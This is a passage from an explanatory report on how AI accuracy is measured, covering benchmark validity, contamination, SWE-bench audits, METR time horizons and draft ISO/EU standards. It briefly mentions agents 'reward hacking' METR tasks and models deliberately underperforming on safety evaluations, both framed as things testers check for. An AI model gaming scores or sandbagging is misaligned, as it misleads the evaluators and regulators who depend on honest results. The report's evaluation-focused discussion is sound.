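Scores also vary between tests of the same model. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the answer. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Its score can also depend on its scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on one coding benchmark rose significantly in February 2026 after the research group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and usage limits.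 A provider that declares an accuracy level for an agent therefore needs to state the model version, the instructions and the scaffold as well as the metric.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Benchmark designers choose a task and a metric to measure an ability. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. A high score is evidence of the ability only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure.

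*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

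| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses a language model to mark at least some answers | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks for harmlessness can therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

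Benchmark designers often reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model can lose marks even if its reasoning is right. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the format.

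These counts are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out companies' private tests and anything newer than 2024. Still, disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain why almost half the papers offered no evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing.

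Comparing benchmarks with each other can provide such evidence. A benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a "safety" benchmark ranked models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it might be measuring little besides general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

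### Leaked answers and unreliable marking

Language models learn from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. Researchers call this form of leakage "contamination". Benchmark designers can put a unique string of characters, called a "canary", in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. This method fails if a developer doesn't look for the string, or if somebody has copied the questions without it.

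Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, this hardly affects the ranking when the best model scores 40%. But once the best models score about 95%, most of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the key, and a model that scores 99% must be giving some of the key's wrong answers.

Where no key can list every acceptable answer, testers often use another language model as the grader. It is cheap and fast, but it makes two kinds of error:

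Measured accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g

Grading errors can make good and bad models look more alike than they are. Suppose a grader fails 5% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 69.5%, so the grader seems excellent. But a model with a true accuracy of 98% scores only 93.3%, and one at 40% scores 44%.

Testers can correct for this if people mark a sample of the answers and so measure f and g:

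a = (measured accuracy − g) / (1 − f − g)

The correction assumes that the grader treats all models alike. If the grader is more lenient towards one model's style of writing, testers need a separate human-marked sample for each model.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Programming seems easy to score because testers can run the program and see whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request along with the project's code, and writes a change. The change must pass two sets of hidden tests, one that the old code failed and one that checks that nothing else has broken.

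According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and urged other developers to do the same.

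The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that weren't in the report. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one report described a single bug, but the tests covered three.

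The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that a model had trouble with. But about 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI considers them "extremely difficult or impossible" for the most capable model or person. A model working only from the reports should therefore have difficulty scoring much above 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived ranking by a company that tests models, lists a top score of 97% on 1 September 2026. If Vals AI used the same tests, the leading model failed at most 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the flawed ones.

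A strong model may pass these tests by guessing some of the unstated details from the habits of the project. Another likely explanation is that it remembers the problems from training. This contamination was OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three reproduced details of the official solution or the problem text, in places word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the problem text didn't mention. This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its audit found the same problem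 in its own models.

Code that passes the tests is also often not good enough for working programmers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that had passed the tests, and would have rejected many of them. The study covers 95 of the 500 problems, so the exact rejection rate could differ on the others.

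OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. In eight months, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Because broken tasks can either raise or lower a score, nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

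Models did become much better at programming over this period. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contained errors. That error rate is tolerable when models solve half the problems, but it makes the benchmark useless for comparing models that score 96% and 97%. A regulator that had required a minimum score on this benchmark in 2024 would have had to replace that requirement within two years.

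### When the model is right and the key is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both leaked answers and unreliable graders. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. A correct formula can be written in many equivalent forms, so they added numerical values to the questions to make each answer a number, or a series of numbers, that a program could check and a model couldn't easily guess.

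They ran five agents on all 50 problems, once with web access and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with the web | Solved without the web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several more problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, the model's answer was right every time, so the "ground truth" had been less accurate than the system it was meant to judge. This check misses cases where the model makes the same mistake as the specialist, because the answer is marked correct and nobody reviews it. After experts re-graded the answers, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reported broken evaluations and near-perfect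 performance on leading physics benchmarks.

The last row of the table shows how misleading a single run can be. GLM 5.3 did better without the web, largely because in the run with the web it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through. Even with 50 unrelated problems, a score of 49 would give a 95% interval from about 90% to nearly 100%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the problems are linked.

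The score covers calculations with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues stress that physicists must also decide which questions are worth asking, and in their experience current agents are poor at this. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this weakness.

### Measuring agents in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a scale that doesn't depend on one benchmark's points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it:

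1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. Staff look for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets the marks without doing the work, and re-score those runs.
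4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic one, which we can write as:

Chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical agent with h = 10 hours and k = 1, the time horizon varies greatly with how much reliability the user needs.

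| Success rate the user needs | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 36 seconds |

METR publishes 50% and 80% figures but no 99% figure, because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The smooth curve is also least reliable in the last two rows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI models barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

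Estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved most of the tasks, and few were long enough to show its limit. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. Details of the analysis also began to matter more. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

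The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the doubling time could also be wrong.

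In November 2026 METR published an update with tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

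Cost is one obstacle to reliable scoring. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months, such a set will soon be too easy to show the limits of what they can do.

The other obstacle is work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are the judgment of a few experts, though, and are harder to extend into a trend line than a measurement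 in hours.

### Half the time is far from reliable

A 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress. As a safety requirement it would be absurd, since nobody would let an agent change patients' prescriptions if it got half of them wrong. Long tasks also require much higher reliability at each step than people tend to expect. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task:

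Chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails almost two-thirds of its 100-step tasks if its mistakes are independent and it corrects none of them. Real agents can do better because they often notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that fixes nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 99.9% per step and completes about 90% of the tasks. Mistakes may also depend on each other, as when an agent misreads its instructions at the start and gets every later step wrong. Testers should therefore measure success on whole tasks rather than calculate it from accuracy on single steps.

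Two agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how predictable they are. One might always complete the same half of the tasks, while the other completes each task half the time. The first is much safer to use, because an employer can find out which tasks to keep for people. According to METR's page, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had varying success with the rest. But six attempts aren't enough to establish high reliability, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task has a 26% chance of succeeding all six times.

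### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, NIST is addressing these problems, but slowly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to testing language models. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

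A companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, came out in February. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to state the statistical assumptions behind a score. A summary by the research lab Future Ethics highlights the report's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all the similar questions the test could have contained.

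Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and is always right on the same 70. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Its generalised accuracy could still be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. An evaluator who treats the 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence gets 67% to 73%, which is far too narrow. NIST's method avoids this by estimating the model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form:

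Log-odds of a right answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

NIST tried this approach on 22 language models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Difficulty estimates can also flag questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong.

In August, NIST issued a further draft for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. This method suits the provider of a CV ranker better than a general benchmark does.

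There is less guidance on testing agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent tests to other publications because these tests raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and the closed environments in which agents run. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so readers can't use it to decide what score is good enough.

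In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for developers of the underlying models. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

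Signatories to that chapter agree to evaluate their models with scientific rigour. Their results must be correct for the test setting (internal validity), hold outside that setting (external validity), and be obtainable again by others (reproducibility). Signatories must also try hard to bring out everything the model can do, allow for the possibility that it deliberately underperforms, and in most cases let qualified outsiders test it. The code sets no scores, so each developer defines its own risk levels and justifies which ones it accepts, much as a provider does under Article 15.

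An employer can't use an evaluation under the code to judge whether a CV ranker is accurate, because the evaluation tests for rare successes and the employer needs to know about rare failures. Rare successes matter under the code because if a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Better tests

Testers already use remedies for several of these weaknesses. Unpublished questions prevent most contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST has long tested face recognition in a similar way. Blind tests need an organisation that can keep the questions secret and pay for new ones, since each set loses value once people publish it or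 discuss it online.

Repeated runs and error bars are cheap by comparison. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 physics problems with web access cost $116, so ten runs would have cost under $1,200. Models can also help check the tests. For its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the code, run the tests and look for faults in the tasks. The engineers reviewed the tasks that this automated screening had flagged, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them. But they didn't review the tasks it hadn't flagged, so the audit doesn't show how many faults the screening missed.

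Tests on real work are the most informative, and AI systems usually score lowest on them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set (Newsroom America). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and suit a newcomer, whereas employees rely on knowledge of their own projects.

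The provider of a CV ranker can run a test of this kind without solving the general problem. It can fix the model version and the instructions, collect unpublished CVs, have several recruiters mark them, and run each CV through the ranker many times. It still would not know how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the model's supplier replaces it with a new version, which may happen every few months.

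## What do the technical standards specify so far?

A provider that tests its CV ranker this way still chooses the metric, test size and pass mark itself. Technical standards should narrow those choices. A standard can define terms, list methods to choose from, prescribe a particular test, or set a limit a product must meet. The main documents on AI accuracy and robustness do the first three to varying degrees, but their public drafts, samples and abstracts contain no limit for any system.

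Most of these documents come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. The European committee, JTC 21, writes its own standards and can also adopt ISO/IEC texts. Standards bodies usually offer the abstract and some sample pages for free and sell the full text. DIN, the German standards body, charges €149.80 to download *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its edition of a 58-page draft on computer vision, and ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for 16 pages on robustness. Harmonised standards may become easier to obtain. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in their disclosure, and the European Commission notes in its request that people may therefore apply for access to them.

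In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility. A provider only has to meet the "shall" statements to comply.

### What a mature standard fixes

The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, sets both the test method and the pass limit, which leaves very little for the manufacturer to decide. A laboratory fits the helmet to a headform that contains an acceleration sensor and drops it onto steel anvils. It must hit a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second, the speed reached in a fall of about 1.5 metres, and a kerb-shaped anvil at 4.57 metres per second, reached in a fall of about 1.06 metres. The headform's peak acceleration must not exceed 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. The standard also fixes the shape of the anvils and requires tests on helmets that have been heated to 50 °C, cooled to −20 °C or artificially aged.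 Two laboratories that test the same model should therefore reach the same result.

A precise test can still miss part of the danger. In the helmet test, the headform falls straight down, but a cyclist often hits the road at an angle, which twists the head. The 250 g limit is also partly a judgment about acceptable risk, because injuries don't begin at one particular acceleration.

A standard can also set a statistical limit. ISO 15197:2013 covers the blood sugar meters that people with diabetes use at home. The manufacturer must test the meter on at least 100 people with three batches of test strips. At least 95% of the readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at higher levels. This is a closer model for AI than the helmet standard, because it limits how often a device may be wrong and by how much.

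### Robustness: the ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of the main series on robustness, gives an overview of existing methods. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a provider could comply with.

Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, the kind of proof that verification tools produce. BSI, the British standards body, says one reason to use them is that testing every input is impossible. According to its abstract, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* explains how to "select, apply and manage" such methods. The provider has to specify in detail how the system should respond to a change before trying to prove anything. The abstract mentions no minimum size for the change, though, and a proof can be valid even if it covers a camera movement of only a hundredth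 of a millimetre.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is more demanding. ISO (2025) circulated it as a draft in December 2025. A provider that follows the draft has to:

1. describe the conditions in which the system will work and the changes it should withstand;
2. choose a suitable performance metric, set thresholds, and justify the thresholds in writing;
3. test the effect of each change separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations;
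4. repeat the tests during use on fresh, representative data, at a frequency that depends on the risk.

These steps cover all four parts of a robustness claim that Freiesleben and Grote identified, which would be a real gain over Article 15.

The draft offers three ways to decide whether a system is robust. The provider can measure how much performance drops between normal and changed conditions. It can count how often the system fails a specific test, for example when a program swaps neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors. Or it can estimate the probability that a change within a given range will produce a wrong response. The draft also describes two more technical measures, but recommends using them only to compare one network with another.

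For all three, the provider sets the threshold in advance, taking into account "the task, domain, specific use case and context" as well as existing knowledge and good practice. The melanoma detector, whose worst drop between hospitals was 19 points, counts as robust if the provider set the threshold at 20 points but not at 10. Either choice can comply with the draft, as long as the provider documents a justification.

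The rule about setting thresholds in advance also has a gap. A provider that has set none by the end of the planning stage can set one during development, based on "a baseline performance evaluation". It can therefore see how well the system performs before deciding what level to require. The provider must still set the threshold before the final assessment, so it cannot base the threshold on those results.

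The provider has almost as much freedom in choosing the test conditions. One example in the draft is speech recognition software for German as spoken in Germany, which puts Austrian German outside the intended domain. The provider can test on Austrian speakers, on Austrian and Swiss speakers, or on every other German-speaking community, "depending on the stakeholder's objectives". As with the hospitals, a shorter list makes the test easier to pass.

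Some of the methods in the draft are weak. One treats low entropy, meaning low uncertainty in a network's outputs, as a sign of robustness. The program that calls every mole "benign" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, so it would look perfectly robust. The method is optional, and a competent provider wouldn't rely on it alone, but the draft contains no warning about this failure.

The draft covers deliberate attacks in one short clause, under which a provider "can" measure how often the network errs when an attacker may change the input by up to a fixed amount. It suggests attacks such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes the input in a single step, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many small steps. The draft does not set the maximum change, the number of steps or a minimum strength for the attack, and it does not require an attack designed for the particular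 defence. Many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke would have scored well on a test like this.

### Accuracy: formulas for classes, text and images

The documents on accuracy mainly cover how to calculate it. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 deals with classification, such as sorting moles into harmless and cancerous, and sets out how to measure performance with metrics like recall and precision. A revision will extend it to systems that predict a number, group similar cases or make recommendations. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards site, listed the revision as still in development.

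ISO/IEC 23282, also unfinished in July, will do a similar job for systems that process language. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the standard defines evaluation methods, explains how to choose and interpret them, and sets requirements for carrying them out. A CV ranker reads text but produces a ranking, so its provider may need both this standard and the revised 4213. ISO and IEC have also approved a new project, 26200, to define testing methods and performance criteria for large language models.

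The draft European standard on computer vision, prEN 18281, is the most developed of the European texts on accuracy. National standards bodies received it for comment in March 2026. The sample pages of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) list 39 entries for metrics, many of them for specialised tasks such as following several people through a video. The draft explicitly rejects a single metric for all computer vision, because finding objects in a picture and generating a realistic one have different criteria for success.

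Some of the draft's requirements would solve problems that mislead buyers today. If one class is much rarer than another in the test data, users of a metric sensitive to this imbalance "shall implement" balanced accuracy or another established remedy. The maker of a skin cancer app, for example, could no longer rely on statistical accuracy alone. The draft also requires every calculation to be fully reproducible and, for some metrics, requires the provider to state settings that affect the result.

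Expected calibration error shows why the settings matter. It measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The tester sorts the predictions into equal ranges of confidence, called bins, and calculates:

Expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin × gap between accuracy and average confidence in the bin)

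Suppose half of a model's predictions have 65% confidence and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time. With two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, all the predictions fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero. With ten bins, the two halves fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 10 points, so the error is 10 points. The draft requires the provider to state the number of bins, so a careful reader can notice when that number could hide errors, but the provider still chooses it.

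The closest prEN 18281 comes to setting a limit is its material on the "typical ranges of values" that each method produces. This material is for information only. It could help an authority notice an unusually poor score, but a provider doesn't have to reach the typical range. The text also needs more editing. For example, the March version describes a metric that combines "X key types of errors", where X is evidently a placeholder for a number.

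The table compares these documents with the helmet standard.

| Document | Status | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | Lists options | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Explains how to choose and manage proofs | None in the abstract |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed | Prescribes steps and lists tests to choose from | The provider sets its own |
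| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published 2022, revision in development | Defines metrics and how to measure them | None in the abstract |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | In development | Defines metrics for language and how to apply them | None in the abstract |
| prEN 18281 | Draft of March 2026 | Defines metrics for images and how to calculate and report them | None, only typical ranges |
| EN 1078 (bicycle helmets) | In use | Prescribes the apparatus and the test | 250 g |

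These documents also depend on one another. For statistical accuracy, precision and recall, prEN 18281 refers to numbered clauses in the revision of 4213, which was still unfinished in spring 2026. A provider that bought the draft of prEN 18281 then couldn't yet buy the standard it cites for the definition of accuracy.

### The European standard on accuracy and robustness

None of these documents covers accuracy or robustness for high-risk systems in general. JTC 21 planned to cover them in a series called the AI trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229). The series originally had two parts, with accuracy and robustness together in Part 2.

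In early 2026 that joint draft seemed close to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The first round of comments closed on 6 January, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, 2025). ETUC's newsletter reports that the working group dealt with the remaining objections on 28 and 30 January. Its final version was due to go to the European Commission around the time the newsletter came out in February, with the public enquiry to follow.

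The joint draft then disappeared from the lists. As of 11 March, the Serbian catalogue has a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By July, Luxembourg's data sheet titled Part 2 "Transparency" and listed no part on accuracy or robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, new projects began on 4 August for Part 4, on accuracy alone, and Part 5, on robustness.

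| Part of prEN 18229 | February 2026 | July 2026 | After 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Transparency |
| 3 | – | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| 4 | – | – | Accuracy |
| 5 | – | – | Robustness |

The standards bodies' public records give no reason for the split and don't show how much of the joint draft will be kept in the new parts. DIN's entries for Parts 4 and 5 contain a start date but no draft and no date for an enquiry. In the public description of Part 4, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* states that the document will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for accuracy and isn't specific to any sector.

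The renumbering has caused some confusion. The March draft on computer vision still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but that part now covers transparency. DIN lists a draft edition of Part 2, dated January 2027, under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency. A provider that ordered it by title would probably receive the wrong standard.

### How far ahead the other standards are

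In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of late 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the decision an "exceptional and temporary measure". Several other AI Act standards have since moved ahead of those on accuracy and robustness.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider organises its work. It failed its first vote, which closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reports that too few national members voted in favour, that those members represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. The drafters spent five days in London in early March working on the disputed points, and the standard was published by July, so a failed vote doesn't have to mean years of delay.

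CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on identifying and reducing risks, went to public enquiry in May 2026. The logging draft did too, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its submission date as 28 May. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is from the same month. The human oversight draft followed in the summer, and its German enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

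CEN expects to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, about a year after its enquiry began. If the accuracy and robustness standards take as long, their drafts would have to go to enquiry by the start of December 2026 to be ready when the rules for Annex III systems apply on 2 December 2027. The quality management standard took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the drafts could go to enquiry as late as about March 2027. The Commission also needs time to assess the finished standards before providers can rely on them for a presumption of conformity.

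The Commission's request for the standards also limits the drafters' time. Its deadline of 31 August 2025 had long passed when work on Parts 4 and 5 began, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission replaced its first request, from 2023, partly because the drafters needed more time, and it may have to extend the deadline again.

### Do the drafts meet the official demands?

In its request, the European Commission allows specifications based on technology, a process or a methodology, provided they are detailed enough to ensure compliance. It requires verifiable criteria only "where applicable" and does not ask for a numerical threshold for every system, so a standard that prescribes how to choose a threshold, without naming one, could satisfy the request.

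The JRC expected such a standard to contain explicit criteria and priorities for choosing between metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and rules on the evidence a provider must keep. Documents that offer only guidance, such as the overview in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, can't support a presumption of conformity. The JRC also warned that a long list of requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract or open-ended.

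prEN 18281 handles calculation well by these criteria. Two auditors with the same pictures, labels and outputs should arrive at the same score, and they can check whether the provider dealt with rare classes and reported its settings. This part of the draft resembles the helmet standard's description of its apparatus.

The drafts give much weaker guidance on how to choose a threshold. Under ISO/IEC 24029-3, an auditor can verify that a threshold exists, that the provider set it before the final assessment, and that the file contains a justification. But the auditor has almost nothing to check the justification against. A provider could cite "context" and "good practice" to justify a limit of either 10 or 20 points. The JRC warned about this kind of open requirement, though ISO and IEC did not write the document for the AI Act.

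That origin causes a second problem, because the Commission wants harmonised standards to follow ISO/IEC texts only where these fit the Act's definitions and purpose. ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats resistance to attack as part of robustness, whereas the Act places it under cybersecurity. The draft also requires organisations to identify "risks to robustness", but the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For a melanoma detector, a 10-point fall in recall and a 10-point fall in specificity are equally large drops in performance, but the first means more missed cancers and the second means more unnecessary appointments. A European standard could reuse the draft's testing steps, but it would need to require providers to take this difference in harm into account.

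The JRC expected a few general standards to contain the core requirements and refer to more specialised documents for detail. So far, the specialised documents are further along. A provider can look up how to calculate dozens of image metrics, but the rules for deciding which score is good enough are expected in Parts 4 and 5, which have no public draft.

The logging draft suggests what such rules might look like. It requires the provider to answer set questions about each dangerous situation, such as whether the harm would be irreversible, and sets no universal retention period. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to discover it and trace its cause. An auditor can check both the answer and the retention period. An accuracy standard could use the same structure and require, for instance, that the whole confidence interval be above the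 provider's threshold whenever an error could cause irreversible harm.

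## Is weak measurement the reason the rules are vague?

Even a standard written like the logging draft would leave the accuracy threshold to the provider. One possible reason is that nobody can measure most AI systems well enough to set a threshold for them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Authorities can enforce a numerical limit only if they have a repeatable test to check it with.
2. The test must predict how well a system performs in use, or the limit protects nobody.
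3. For many uses of AI, no such test exists.
4. Standards bodies therefore ask providers to choose a metric and a threshold, justify the choice and document it.

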